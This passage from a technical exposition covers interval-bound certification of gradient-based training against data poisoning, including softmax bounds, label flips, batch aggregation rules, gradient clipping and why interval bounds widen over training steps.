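again with sums over the other classes. Sosnin and colleagues use this formula in *Abstract Gradient Training*. In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues derive an equivalent one and prove from the same monotonicity that it is sound and tight for each probability.

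The earlier paper, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, prints a slightly different formula. There Sosnin and colleagues sum over all classes, including c itself. The term for c should be exp(s_c − s_c) = 1, but the formula has exp(u_c − l_c) in the lower limit and exp(l_c − u_c) in the upper one. With two logits, each in [0, 1], the two versions give:

| Sum in the denominator | Lower limit | Upper limit |
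|---|---|---|
| All classes, including c | 0.184 | 1.359 |
| Other classes, plus 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

The first version is sound but allows a probability above 1. Capping it at 1 would still leave an interval much wider than necessary. Lorenz and colleagues present this formula as the naive approach and point out that it puts one logit at its upper and lower limits simultaneously, which is impossible.

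Large logits cause a separate problem because, in single precision, exp(s) overflows to infinity when s exceeds about 88 and becomes zero below about −104. Ordinary software avoids this by subtracting the largest logit from all of them, which leaves the softmax unchanged. With intervals, subtracting one common offset can fail. Suppose one logit is 0 and the other lies in [−10, 150]. The upper bound on the first class's probability uses the logits 0 and −10, and should be 0.99995. If a program subtracts 150, the largest possible logit, from both, it computes exp(−150) and exp(−160), gets zero for each, and divides zero by zero.

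*FullCert* therefore uses two offsets, one for each limit:

a_lower = max{l_c, uⱼ for j ≠ c} and a_upper = max{u_c, lⱼ for j ≠ c}.

Each is the largest logit in its own limit. In the example, a_upper is 0 and the calculation succeeds. The form with differences of logits also avoids the failure, because an overflow in the denominator gives a probability of zero. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, call that form generally preferable for numerical stability.

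### What a label flip does

If the attacker can flip the label, y_c can be 0 or 1, and the loss gradient for class c lies in

[p_L − 1, p_U],

where p_L and p_U are the limits on the probability. The width is 1 + (p_U − p_L), which is at least 1 even if the parameters and features are known exactly. For an unflipped example, the interval can never be wider than 1, because only the probability varies.

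Altered features usually have a much smaller direct effect on the loss gradient than flipped labels. With two classes and a single logit s, the probability is the sigmoid of s, whose slope is at most 1/4. If a change in the features moves the logit by at most 0.1 in either direction, the loss gradient varies by at most 0.05. A label flip makes this range at least twenty times as wide. Sosnin and colleagues saw the effect of this difference when they trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on a two-dimensional toy dataset of interleaving half-moons. Five flipped labels loosened the bounds about as much as altered features in 200 examples.

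If a label may have been flipped, the sign of the gradient is also unknown. For a clean example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the labelled class's logit is always negative, so a step on that example alone raises that logit. With a possible flip, the derivative lies in [p_L − 1, p_U]. This interval contains zero, as does every gradient interval that backpropagation computes from it.

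Restricting the attacker can narrow this interval, but more precise arithmetic cannot, because the attacker can choose either label. For example, if attackers can only relabel images of a 4 as a 9, then only two entries of the label vector are uncertain for those images, and the others stay at zero. Sosnin and colleagues mention that such targeted flips allow stronger bounds.

### Why more classes give looser bounds

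Both papers by Sosnin and colleagues report weaker guarantees for multi-class problems than for regression or binary classification, and attribute this to the loose interval bounds on multi-class cross-entropy.

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, and subtracting two intervals adds their widths. A binary classifier can avoid this by using a single logit s in [l, u], for which Lorenz and colleagues give the exact bounds

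[sigmoid(l) − y, sigmoid(u) − y].

If s lies in [−0.5, 0.5], this interval is 0.245 wide. If there are two logits, each in [−0.5, 0.5], their difference lies in [−1, 1], and the width grows to 0.462.

The second effect comes from bounding the probabilities separately. The probabilities sum to 1, and so do the entries of the label, so the components of the loss gradient must sum to zero. A box cannot express this constraint. For example, with ten classes and every logit in [0, 1], each probability lies in [0.039, 0.232], but the box includes the point where all ten are 0.232 and sum to 2.32.

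The lost constraint leads to wider gradient bounds during backpropagation. If a hidden neuron feeds all ten logits with weight 1, changing its value shifts all the logits equally. The probabilities stay the same, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that value is zero. Interval arithmetic instead adds ten separate intervals and gets [−0.61, 1.32]. If the label may also be flipped, it allows each entry of the label to be 0 or 1 independently and gets [−9.61, 2.32].

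Real weights differ, but any part they share causes the same error. A program could reduce this error by subtracting a constant, such as the average nominal weight, from a neuron's ten outgoing weights before the multiplication. This does not change the true derivative because the components of the loss gradient sum to zero.

### Hinge loss

The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yŷ), with labels −1 and +1. It penalizes an output that is on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side but too close to it. The loss gradient is −y if yŷ < 1 and 0 if yŷ > 1. For a clean example with label +1 and output in [l, u], there are three cases:

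- If u < 1, the gradient is exactly −1.
- If l > 1, it is exactly 0.
- If the interval contains 1, it lies in [−1, 0].

Uncertainty in the output affects the loss gradient only near the threshold, where even a very narrow output interval gives a gradient interval of width 1. Loose bounds from the forward pass can therefore make the loss gradient appear uncertain when it is not.

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz et al.) illustrates how interval bounds become loose in the forward pass, using a network with two inputs in [0, 2] and the output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Interval arithmetic bounds the output by [−4, 2], but the true range is [−4, 0] because ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is always at least as large as ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With label +1, the interval for the output extends past the threshold at 1, which gives a loss gradient in [−1, 0], although the true gradient is −1 for every allowed input.

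Under the hinge loss, a flipped label can change the sign of the gradient. If the output must lie between −1 and 1, the gradient is −1 for the positive label and +1 for the negative label, so the interval is [−1, 1], twice the minimum width under cross-entropy. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin et al.) gives [0, 1] as the range of a poisoned label for this loss, but the hinge formula needs labels coded as −1 and +1, not 0 and 1. With [0, 1], the bound on the gradient would be [−1, 0], which excludes the +1 produced by a flip to the negative class. The label's range must be [−1, 1] for the bound to be sound.

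### Interval backpropagation

The rest of the backward pass is the same for every loss. Let dₖ be the derivative of the loss with respect to aₖ, the values in layer k before the ReLU. At the last layer, dₖ is the loss gradient. Each earlier layer follows from the one after it:

1. The gradient for the biases bₖ is dₖ itself.
2. The gradient for the weights Wₖ is dₖzₖ₋₁ᵀ. For a single weight, this is the derivative at the neuron that the weight leads to, multiplied by the hidden value it comes from.
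3. The derivative with respect to the hidden values zₖ₋₁ is Wₖᵀdₖ. The transposed matrix Wₖᵀ sends each neuron's derivative back along the connections that the forward pass used.
4. Multiplying entry by entry with the slopes of the ReLU gives dₖ₋₁ = ReLU′(aₖ₋₁) ∘ (Wₖᵀdₖ).

Sosnin and colleagues replace every quantity with its interval and every product with an interval product. The weights and hidden values already have intervals from the forward pass. The slope of the ReLU follows from the interval [l, u] for the neuron's input:

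- It is 0 if u ≤ 0.
- It is 1 if l > 0.
- It lies in [0, 1] if the interval contains both zero and positive numbers.

In the third case, the derivative's interval expands to include zero. For example, if the derivative arriving at the neuron lies in [2, 3], the derivative leaving it lies in [0, 3]. This happens even when the input interval is narrow. For an input in [−0.001, 0.001], the hidden value lies in [0, 0.001], but the slope can still be 0 or 1. As the attack weakens, the intervals in the forward pass therefore narrow smoothly, but the slopes become certain only one neuron at a time, when each neuron's input interval no longer includes zero.

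Evaluating the ReLU's slope only at l and u is enough to bound it because the slope is monotone. This doesn't work for the sigmoid, whose slope is 0.105 at both ends of [−2, 2] but reaches 0.25 in between.

The transposed product has the same weakness as the matrix products of the forward pass. With the typical random weights described earlier, radii that have already grown about fourfold per layer in the forward pass grow by about the same factor per layer in the backward pass.

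### The backward pass of the small network

For the network f(x) = v · ReLU(w · x), the forward pass on a poisoned copy gave a hidden value in [0.81, 1.21] and an output in [0.324, 0.726]. The label is 1, and the attacker cannot change it. The loss gradient lies in

[2(0.324 − 1), 2(0.726 − 1)] = [−1.352, −0.548].

The gradient for v is the loss gradient times the hidden value:

[−1.352, −0.548] · [0.81, 1.21] = [−1.636, −0.444].

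For w, the other factors are v, the slope of the ReLU (which is 1, because the neuron's input is certainly positive) and x:

[−1.352, −0.548] · [0.4, 0.6] · 1 · [0.9, 1.1] = [−0.892, −0.197].

The nominal gradients, −1 for v and −0.5 for w, lie inside these intervals. An unpoisoned copy goes through the same calculation with x fixed at 1. Since the network is so small, elementary calculus can find the true range of each gradient for comparison:

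| Copy | Gradient for | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | v | [−1.408, −0.612] | [−1.232, −0.748] |
| Unpoisoned | w | [−0.768, −0.272] | [−0.556, −0.408] |
| Poisoned | v | [−1.636, −0.444] | [−1.249, −0.663] |
| Poisoned | w | [−0.892, −0.197] | [−0.556, −0.362] |

For a poisoned copy, the true range for v is half as wide as its interval bound, and the true range for w is less than a third as wide as its bound. All of this over-approximation comes from the backward pass, because the forward pass had none.

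### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic computes the lower limit of −1.636 for v by multiplying a loss gradient of −1.352 by a hidden value of 1.21. But the loss gradient can be −1.352 only if the hidden value is 0.81, which makes the output as small as possible. No attack can make the hidden value 0.81 and 1.21 at the same time.

This happens because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of the hidden value as unrelated, which is known as the dependency problem. In the simplest case, h − h is always zero, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] for h in [0, 1].

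Writing h for the hidden value, the gradient for v is

2(vh − 1)h.

The two occurrences of h have opposite effects on the size of the gradient. A larger hidden value brings the output closer to the label, which shrinks the error, but the gradient also multiplies the error by that value. These effects partly cancel, and both ends of the true range occur at h = 1.21, one with v = 0.4 and the other with v = 0.6. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation and adds the effects together. The gradient for w is 2(vwx − 1)vx, in which both v and x occur twice, so its bound is even looser.

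Narrowing the intervals does not fix this. If every range in the example is ten times narrower, the interval bound for v goes from twice as wide as the true range to almost three times as wide.

The interval bound also depends on how the formula is written. Multiplying out the gradient for v gives 2vh² − 2h, which equals the factored form for every v and h. Evaluating it with interval arithmetic, however, gives [−1.895, 0.137]. This interval is wider than the previous one and contains zero, so it no longer shows that the gradient is negative. The factored form, which backpropagation uses, gives the tighter bound here, but neither bound is exact.

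Repeated variables are unavoidable in backpropagation. The gradient for a weight contains the hidden value that the weight multiplied in the forward pass, and that value also affects the loss gradient. The transposed product in step 3 uses weights that also helped determine the output. A ReLU's slope and hidden value are also related, since a neuron with slope 0 has the value 0, but intervals allow slope 0 together with a positive value. An affine form, which writes each quantity as a weighted sum of shared error symbols, can represent much of this dependence.

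### Linear bounds on the backward pass

CROWN reduces the dependency problem in the forward pass and might also do so in the backward pass. Sosnin and colleagues point out that CROWN works for any chain of functions with linear upper and lower bounds, so for many losses a single CROWN calculation could cover both passes and express each gradient in terms of the original inputs. However, they found the tightest bounds by using intervals or CROWN for the forward pass and plain intervals for the backward pass.

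They attribute this to the loss gradient, whose linear bounds tend to be loose, and cite Wei and colleagues on the softmax. That paper compared several kinds of softmax bounds using randomly generated logits, each uncertain by 1 in either direction. For low-probability classes, the older linear upper bound was on average at least ten times as far from the true value as a constant bound computed from the ranges of the logits. The linear lower bound was tighter than the constant one.

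An example with two classes shows how the upper bound fails. Let the first logit be smaller than the second by between 3 and 7. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(t)), with t in [3, 7], so it never exceeds 0.047. The older method builds its upper bound in two stages:

1. It bounds exp(t) from below with a tangent line. To stay non-negative on the whole range, the line touches the curve at t = 4, which makes it 0 at t = 3, where the true value is 20.
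2. The denominator 1 + exp(t) can therefore appear to be as small as 1. The method bounds the reciprocal from above with a straight line over this enlarged range.

The resulting upper bound falls from 1 at t = 3 to 0.80 at t = 7. It is linear in the logits, as CROWN requires, but the constant upper bound of 0.047 is much tighter.

Part of this objection may be out of date. Wei and colleagues also constructed tighter, curved bounds on the softmax, and CROWN can directly use the tangent planes they took to these bounds. On one medium-sized image classifier with self-attention, where the softmax appears inside the network, the share of test images certified at a given perturbation rose from 30% to about 72%. These bounds might make a combined pass more competitive for cross-entropy.

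CROWN also faces obstacles besides the softmax. The squared error has a linear gradient, so its first backward step needs no relaxation, but the next steps multiply that gradient by uncertain weights and hidden values. CROWN would need linear bounds on each of these products. The derivative of the ReLU is even less suited to linear bounds because it jumps from 0 to 1. On the input range [−1, 2], an upper line that equals 0 at −1 must reach at least 1 at 0, so it rises to at least 3 at 2, where the derivative is only 1. A constant upper bound of 1 is often better, and intervals already provide it.

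## Averaging and clipping gradients when only some examples are poisoned

Backpropagation gives an interval for each coordinate of each example's gradient, where a coordinate is the entry for one parameter. The next operation averages these gradients over the batch. Adding intervals and dividing them by a fixed number is easy, but bounding the average is harder because the attacker can alter only n of the b examples, and nobody knows which ones.

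### The naive average

The simplest sound bound treats every example as poisoned, adding up the poisoned-data intervals and dividing by b. This suits the attacker in *FullCert*, who may alter every training input. When n is smaller, the bound is looser than necessary. In some experiments on household electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues used batches of 10,000 examples and let the attacker alter 100 of them. This bound would allow for 10,000 altered examples, 100 times as many as the attacker could alter.

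### The rule for bounded changes

A tighter rule uses two intervals for each example. Take one coordinate of the gradient. Let [lᵢ, uᵢ] contain its value for example i as given, with the parameters anywhere in their box. Let [l̃ᵢ, ũᵢ] contain its value if the attacker may alter the example as well. The difference ũᵢ − uᵢ is the excess, the most that altering example i can add to the upper limit. Write topₖ for the sum of the k largest numbers in a list and bottomₖ for the sum of the k smallest. The descent direction then lies between

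Δ_L = (1/b) · (Σ lᵢ − topₙ{lᵢ − l̃ᵢ}) and

Δ_U = (1/b) · (Σ uᵢ + topₙ{ũᵢ − uᵢ}).

To prove these bounds for any parameters in the box, let P be any set of n examples that includes all the altered ones. Examples in P have gradients of at most ũᵢ, whether or not the attacker altered them, and all other examples have gradients of at most uᵢ. The sum of the gradients is therefore at most Σ uᵢ plus the excesses ũᵢ − uᵢ of the examples in P, which add up to at most the sum of the n largest excesses. Dividing by b gives Δ_U, and the same argument with the signs reversed gives Δ_L.

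If n equals b, the rule becomes the naive average. If only some examples come from an untrusted source, selecting only from those tightens the bound further. Finding the n largest excesses takes time proportional to b for each parameter, and graphics processors can handle many parameters at once.

In the running example, the batch holds four copies of one example, and n = 1. The upper limit on the gradient of v is −0.612 for a clean copy and −0.444 for a poisoned one, so the upper limit on the descent direction is

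(4 · (−0.612) + 0.168)/4 = −0.570,

where 0.168 is the excess, −0.444 − (−0.612). The other limits follow in the same way:

| Bound on the descent direction | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| No copy altered in this batch | [−1.408, −0.612] | [−0.768, −0.272] |
| One copy altered | [−1.465, −0.570] | [−0.799, −0.253] |
| Every copy altered (naive average) | [−1.636, −0.444] | [−0.892, −0.197] |
| True range with one copy altered | [−1.236, −0.727] | [−0.556, −0.396] |

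With one altered copy, the remaining over-approximation comes entirely from the per-example intervals. If the rule starts from the true ranges of the per-example gradients instead, it gives exactly the last row.

### What averaging does not dilute

Averaging divides the attacker's direct influence by b, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from earlier steps. The interval for v is 0.895 wide, of which 0.796 comes from the uncertain parameters and 0.099 from the altered copy. With 4,000 copies instead of four, one altered copy would add about 0.0001, but the 0.796 from the parameters would remain.

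In a batch of varied examples, part of this inherited width can be spurious. Consider a linear model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with the squared error, and two examples with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) and labels y and y′. Their gradients for θ₁ are

2(θ₁ + θ₂ − y) and 2(θ₁ − θ₂ − y′).

Suppose that θ₁ is known and θ₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Each gradient then has an interval of width 0.4, and so does the average of the two intervals. But the true average is a single number, because θ₂ cancels. The interval average is too wide because it allows θ₂ to be 0.1 for one example and −0.1 for the other, which is the dependency problem again, now between examples.

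### Choosing the worst examples for each parameter separately

The rule selects the n largest excesses for each parameter separately, but an attacker must choose one set of examples for all parameters. Suppose there are two parameters and three examples, whose excesses are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), and n = 1. The rule selects the first example for the first parameter and the second example for the second parameter. The bound therefore allows a combined excess of (3, 3), which no single example can cause.

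Each limit is exact on its own because each coordinate reaches 3 for some example. Any box that contains (3, 0) and (0, 3) must also contain (3, 3), so a better selection could not shrink it. Requiring the two excesses to add up to at most 4 would exclude that corner, but a box cannot represent that condition. Exact optimization encodings avoid the problem by using binary variables to fix one choice of examples for all parameters.

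The gap can grow with the number of parameters. If each of 1,000 examples can raise the gradient of a different parameter by 3, altering one example raises the sum over all parameters by at most 3, but the bound allows an increase of 3,000. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because the worst examples for one parameter are unlikely to be the worst for all the others.

### Removal

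An attacker who can only delete examples calls for a different rule. It also answers a question that arises when people withdraw their data: how differently could the model have turned out without it? If up to n examples may disappear from a batch, with n smaller than b, the bounds are

Δ_L = bottom₍b₋n₎{lᵢ} / (b − n) and Δ_U = top₍b₋n₎{uᵢ} / (b − n).

To prove the upper bound, suppose that m ≤ n examples disappear. The average gradient of the remaining b − m examples is at most the average of the b − m largest uᵢ. Dropping the smallest number from a list never lowers its average, so dropping the n − m smallest of these uᵢ gives an average at least as large, which is Δ_U.

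"Largest" takes the sign into account, so −1 is larger than −5. *Abstract Gradient Training* describes the values as sorted by magnitude, which a programmer could mistake for sorting by absolute value. If the upper limits are −5 and 1 and n = 1, sorting by absolute value would give an upper bound of −5, but deleting the first example could leave an average of 1.

### Substitution

For a substitution adversary, assume that training clips per-example gradients at level κ, and let lᵢ and uᵢ now bound the clipped gradient. Then

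Δ_L = (1/b) · (bottom₍b₋n₎{lᵢ} − nκ) and

Δ_U = (1/b) · (top₍b₋n₎{uᵢ} + nκ).

The upper bound uses a set of n examples that includes all the replaced ones. Each of these contributes at most κ, whether or not the attacker replaced it. The other b − n examples together contribute at most the sum of the b − n largest uᵢ.

This is the rule for bounded changes with ũᵢ = κ for every example, because the excess κ − uᵢ is largest where uᵢ is smallest. But bounding substitution takes less computation because it needs only the clean interval for each example.

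In the printed proofs of both rules, the later lines mistakenly sum over all b terms after selecting only the b − n largest. Suppose there are two examples with gradients 1 and −1, κ = 1 and n = 1. Replacing the second example with one whose gradient is 1 makes the average 1, but the line in the proof gives an upper bound of (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The theorems have the right sum.

Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, combine removal and substitution in one formula. If the attacker may remove up to r examples and add up to a arbitrary ones, the upper bound is

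(top₍b₋r₎{uᵢ} + aκ) / (b − r + a).

Setting a = 0 gives the removal rule, and setting a = r = n gives the substitution rule. The formula also covers fewer removals or additions, because removing a smallest value or adding the maximum κ never lowers the average.

Removal never gives a wider interval than substitution under the same clipping, because the average of the remaining gradients cannot exceed κ. Sosnin and colleagues compared the rules on a half-moons dataset of 3,000 points, using logistic regression with cubic features. Removal gave the tightest bounds and substitution the loosest. In the running example, removing a copy changes nothing because the four copies are identical. Replacing a copy when κ = 2 widens the interval for v to [−1.556, 0.041], which no longer determines the sign of the gradient.

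### Why substitution needs clipping

Without clipping, no finite interval would be sound. If the attacker changes the label of one copy from 1 to 1,000, that copy's gradient for v becomes 2(0.5 − 1,000) = −1,999 at the nominal parameters, and the average falls from −1 to about −500. A label of a million would lower the average to about −500,000. Clipping each gradient at κ = 2 limits the average to (−3 − 2)/4 = −1.25 in both cases.

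A limit on the data can sometimes replace clipping. In logistic regression on images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, each coordinate of the weight gradient is a pixel value times the difference between a probability and a label, so it lies between −1 and 1 for any image. This gives the same bound as clipping at κ = 1, without changing training. Sosnin and colleagues assume that feature values are bounded when they encode substitution as an optimization problem, but their interval rule relies on clipping.

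Training must clip each example's gradient before averaging. Many training libraries clip the batch gradient instead. MosaicML's *Gradient Clipping* documentation, for example, describes a method that joins the gradients of all parameters into one vector after each batch and scales that vector down if it is too long. A single poisoned example with an enormous gradient would dominate the batch average, and scaling the average down would leave its direction unchanged, so one example could control the whole step, however large the batch. Per-example clipping limits the effect of replacing one example to 2κ/b in each coordinate.

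The certificate covers only training that clips gradients in this way, because without clipping both the nominal and the poisoned runs would follow different paths. Clipping is optional for a bounded adversary.

### Truncation and clipping by Euclidean norm

Truncation acts on each coordinate separately and is monotone, so clipping both endpoints of an interval gives exact bounds. With κ = 1, the interval [−1.408, −0.612] becomes [−1, −0.612].

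The more common method, which the standard private training algorithm DP-SGD also uses, clips by the Euclidean norm. It multiplies the whole gradient g by

s = min(1, κ/‖g‖),

so that its length never exceeds κ. Every coordinate now depends on all the others. To bound s, let mⱼ and Mⱼ be the smallest and largest absolute values in the interval for coordinate j. The norm lies between √(Σ mⱼ²) and √(Σ Mⱼ²), so

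min(1, κ/√(Σ Mⱼ²)) ≤ s ≤ min(1, κ/√(Σ mⱼ²)),

with an upper limit of 1 if all the mⱼ are zero.

For a clean copy in the running example, the norm lies between 0.670 and 1.604. With κ = 1, s lies in [0.624, 1]. Multiplying s by the gradient intervals gives [−1.408, −0.382] for v and [−0.768, −0.170] for w. Both intervals are wider than before, although clipping can only shrink a gradient. This is because the multiplication doesn't account for s being computed from the gradient, so the bounds include cases where a long gradient is left unscaled or a short one is scaled down.

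This part of the looseness is avoidable. A clipped coordinate's absolute value rises with its absolute value before clipping and falls as the absolute values of the other coordinates rise. Its extremes therefore occur at known endpoints of the intervals, as with the softmax. The exact ranges are [−0.982, −0.612] for v and [−0.768, −0.190] for w.

The second problem is the shape of the set, which a better formula does not fix. Clipping by norm allows the gradient of an arbitrary example to lie anywhere in a ball of radius κ. The smallest box around this ball runs from −κ to κ in every coordinate, and its corners lie κ√d from the centre, where d is the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters, the box contains gradients 100 times as long as clipping allows. Even with ten parameters, the ball fills only about 0.25% of the box's volume. Truncation avoids this problem because the set of vectors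 it permits is itself a box.

The mismatch matters because norm clipping needs a larger κ than truncation to leave ordinary gradients unchanged. A gradient with 10,000 coordinates of 0.01 each has norm 1. Truncation leaves it unchanged at κ = 0.01, but norm clipping does so only if κ is at least 1. At these values of κ, the box for an arbitrary example is 100 times as wide in every coordinate under norm clipping as under truncation.

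Wicker and colleagues chose truncation over norm clipping because it suits bound propagation better. Its drawback in ordinary training is that it can change a gradient's direction as well as shorten it. At κ = 0.5, truncation changes the nominal gradient of the running example from (−1, −0.5) to (−0.5, −0.5), so v no longer moves twice as far as the other parameter, whereas norm clipping would preserve that ratio.

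### Raising and lowering the clipping level

A lower κ reduces what an arbitrary example can contribute and also cuts off the ends of the clean intervals. With one of the four copies replaced, the bounds are:

| κ | Nominal direction (v, w) | Bound for v | Bound for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−1, −0.5) | [−1.556, 0.041] | [−1.076, 0.296] |
| 1 | (−1, −0.5) | [−1.000, −0.209] | [−0.826, 0.046] |
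| 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | [−0.500, −0.250] | [−0.500, −0.079] |

Lowering the clipping threshold from 2 to 1 does not change nominal training here, because no nominal gradient exceeds 1. Lowering it to 0.5 makes the signs of both coordinates certain but halves the nominal step for v.

Wicker and colleagues observed this trade-off in a classifier of retinal scans after fine-tuning its last layers on a disease class left out of the original training. Accuracy on the new class ranged from about 0.6 to 0.86 and depended strongly on the clipping level κ. Lowering κ reduced accuracy but increased the share of predictions that provably stayed the same when examples were added or removed.

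Both papers on poisoning by Sosnin and colleagues report the opposite for a similar task, where raising κ improved certified accuracy but lowered nominal accuracy. Certified accuracy is a different measure, since it counts only predictions that are both correct and stable. A higher κ could therefore raise it by producing a better nominal model, but not if nominal accuracy falls. The substitution rule also suggests that a higher κ should lower certified accuracy, because it widens the interval for any given starting box. The poisoning papers may have reversed the direction of the effect in their description.

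Suitable clipping levels vary widely between tasks. In their privacy experiments, Sosnin and colleagues used κ = 0.9 for retinal scans, 0.06 for a synthetic dataset and 0.02 for film reviews.

### A budget for each batch

All three rules allow n changes in every batch. An attacker limited to n changes in the whole dataset could place them all in any one batch, so the bound for each batch must cover n changes. The resulting certificate is valid for n changes per batch, and therefore also for n changes in the whole dataset, although it is looser than necessary for the whole-dataset limit.

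The household electricity data fills about 205 batches of 10,000. With n = 100, the computation covers about 20,000 altered examples in a single pass over the data, with at most 100 in each batch. If the altered examples can fall anywhere in the dataset, however, the certificate guarantees protection against only 100.

This also affects comparisons between batch sizes. Sosnin and colleagues found tighter bounds with larger batches on this dataset when they kept n at 100 and varied the batch size from 100 to 10,000. In the smallest batches, the attacker could alter every example. The comparison is fair if the attacker can alter only 100 examples in the whole dataset, but if the attacker poisons a fixed percentage of the data, n should grow with the batch size, and larger batches would lose much of their advantage.

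When training passes over the data repeatedly, the rules let the attacker perturb an example differently each time it recurs and also choose a different set of n examples. On handwritten digits, Sosnin and colleagues trained for three epochs with all 60,000 images in one batch. The limits per batch and per dataset are therefore the same within each epoch, but the computation still covers an attacker who flips the labels of a different set of n images in each epoch.

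### When poison is spread at random

When the attacker cannot see the order of the data, a statistical argument bounds the probability that any batch contains more than n poisoned examples. The ordinary rule then applies with that n.

Suppose 100 of 60,000 examples are poisoned and a random shuffle divides the data into ten batches of 6,000. Each batch contains 10 poisoned examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The probability that a particular batch contains more than 22 is about 0.01%, so the probability that any of the ten does is at most about 0.1%. A certificate computed with n = 22 therefore covers this attack with about 99.9% probability, while covering it with certainty would require n = 100. Reusing the same ten batches in later epochs does not change the probability, but a new shuffle in each epoch gives the poisoned examples more chances to cluster in one batch.

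Random selection helps in a similar way in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. The limit is a number ε, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, use the substitution rule to bound the effect of changed records and consider training on a random subset that contains a share q of the data. If the method guarantees ε for the subset, it guarantees

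log(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

for the full dataset. With q = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is about 0.16. The improvement arises because any one record has a 90% chance of never entering training. The same holds for a single poisoned example, but an attacker with 100 of them would still expect to get about ten into the subset.

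## The parameter update and why interval bounds widen

The last operation in a training step multiplies the descent direction by the learning rate α and subtracts the result from the parameters. If a parameter lies in [θ_L, θ_U] and its descent direction in [Δ_L, Δ_U], interval subtraction gives

new θ_L = θ_L − αΔ_U

new θ_U = θ_U − αΔ_L.

The lower limit subtracts the largest possible descent direction, and the upper limit subtracts the smallest. Sosnin and colleagues apply this rule at the end of every training step, and *FullCert* does the same.

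In the running example, where the attacker has altered one of the four copies, the descent direction for v lies in [−1.465, −0.570]. With α = 0.1, the new interval for v runs from 0.4 + 0.057 = 0.457 to 0.6 + 0.1465 = 0.746. The table compares the new intervals with the true ranges, which elementary calculus gives for the same starting box and attacker.

| Parameter | Before the step | Interval after the step | True range after the step |
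|---|---|---|---|
| v | [0.400, 0.600] | [0.457, 0.746] | [0.514, 0.683] |
| w | [0.900, 1.100] | [0.925, 1.180] | [0.951, 1.145] |

Both intervals have become wider, although both true ranges have become narrower. The new width of an interval is

(θ_U − θ_L) + α(Δ_U − Δ_L).

Neither term can be negative, so the width never decreases, and it stays the same only if the descent direction is known exactly. Lorenz and colleagues point out this property in *FullCert*, and it holds for any model, loss or attacker.

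The interval for v would widen even with exact gradient bounds. The true range of the descent direction for v is [−1.236, −0.727]. If the update used that range, the new interval would be [0.473, 0.724], which is still wider than the old one. The subtraction itself loses precision because of the dependency problem, which now arises between a parameter and its own gradient. When v is large, the output is closer to the label, so the upward step is smaller. Interval arithmetic combines the largest v with the largest upward step, which no training run can do.

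The extra width then enters the next forward pass. Two more steps with the same attacker widen the interval for v from 0.29 to 0.41 and then to 0.60. In the third step, the interval for the descent direction includes positive numbers for the first time, so the lower limit for v starts to fall even though training is pushing v upwards.

### Training that contracts

A loss with a single parameter shows how far the two widths can drift apart. Let the loss be ½λ(θ − y)², where y is the best value of θ and λ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the gradient rises. The gradient is λ(θ − y), and one step gives

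θ − αλ(θ − y).

Suppose αλ = 0.1 and y is known. Two training runs that start a distance r apart are 0.9r apart after one step, because the run further from y takes the larger step towards it. Interval arithmetic instead gives the gradient a width of λr and adds α times that to the old width, which makes the new width 1.1r. After 100 steps, the true width is about 0.00003r, while the interval's width is about 13,800r.

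Interval bounds also widen when the uncertainty comes from poisoned labels. Suppose training starts from a known θ and the attacker can shift every label by up to ν. The true width of the range of θ rises towards 2ν but never exceeds it, because shifting the labels by at most ν moves θ by at most ν. The interval width after t steps is 2ν(1.1ᵗ − 1), or about 27,600ν after 100 steps.

The over-approximation is worst where training is most stable. Where λ is negative, as it is in some directions for a neural network, nearby runs move apart and the interval is exact. With αλ = −0.1, for example, the true width and the interval width both grow by a factor of 1.1 per step.

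### Regrouping the terms

For this loss, a little algebra solves the problem. The update is equal to

(1 − αλ)θ + αλy,

in which θ occurs only once. Interval arithmetic now multiplies the width by 0.9, as it should. With poisoned labels, it also gives the correct limit of 2ν.

In a neural network the same trick helps less. With h as the hidden value of a clean copy, the update for v in the running example is

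v − 0.2(vh − 1)h = (1 − 0.2h²)v + 0.2h.

If no copy is altered in the current batch, h lies in [0.9, 1.1]. The regrouped form gives [0.483, 0.723] for the new v, compared with [0.461, 0.741] from the ordinary rule, but the true range is [0.515, 0.683]. The regrouped interval is still wider than the starting interval because h occurs twice, and the formula cannot be rewritten so that every variable occurs only once.

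With several parameters, the bounds also widen because every step encloses a tilted set in an axis-aligned box, which is called the wrapping effect. Affine forms address both problems by letting the parameters and their gradients share error symbols.

Weight decay offers a limited version of the same repair. It multiplies each parameter by 1 − αω before subtracting the gradient step, where ω is a small constant. If a program multiplies the parameter's interval by this factor, the interval shrinks by the same factor. If the program instead subtracts the decay as another gradient term, the interval grows. In the one-parameter example, direct multiplication changes the growth factor from 1 + αλ to 1 + αλ − αω, so the interval shrinks overall only if ω exceeds the curvature λ, and decay that strong would pull the parameter most of the way to zero.

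### The convergence analysis in *FullCert*

Lorenz and colleagues ask when certified training converges at all. They consider a simplified setting, gradient descent on the full dataset with a convex loss, and make three assumptions:

- The gradient is zero only at a single global optimum.
- The gradients are bounded.
- The learning rate decreases but never reaches zero.

They first imagine an exact certifier, which adds no over-approximation. It converges if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on every dataset the attacker could produce. Under these assumptions, poisoning therefore does not prevent convergence, and any failure to converge must come from the bounds.

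For interval bounds, they adapt a proof by Léon Bottou from 1998. It follows the squared distance to the optimum θ*, which changes in one step by

−2α(θ − θ*)∇J(θ) + α²(∇J(θ))²,

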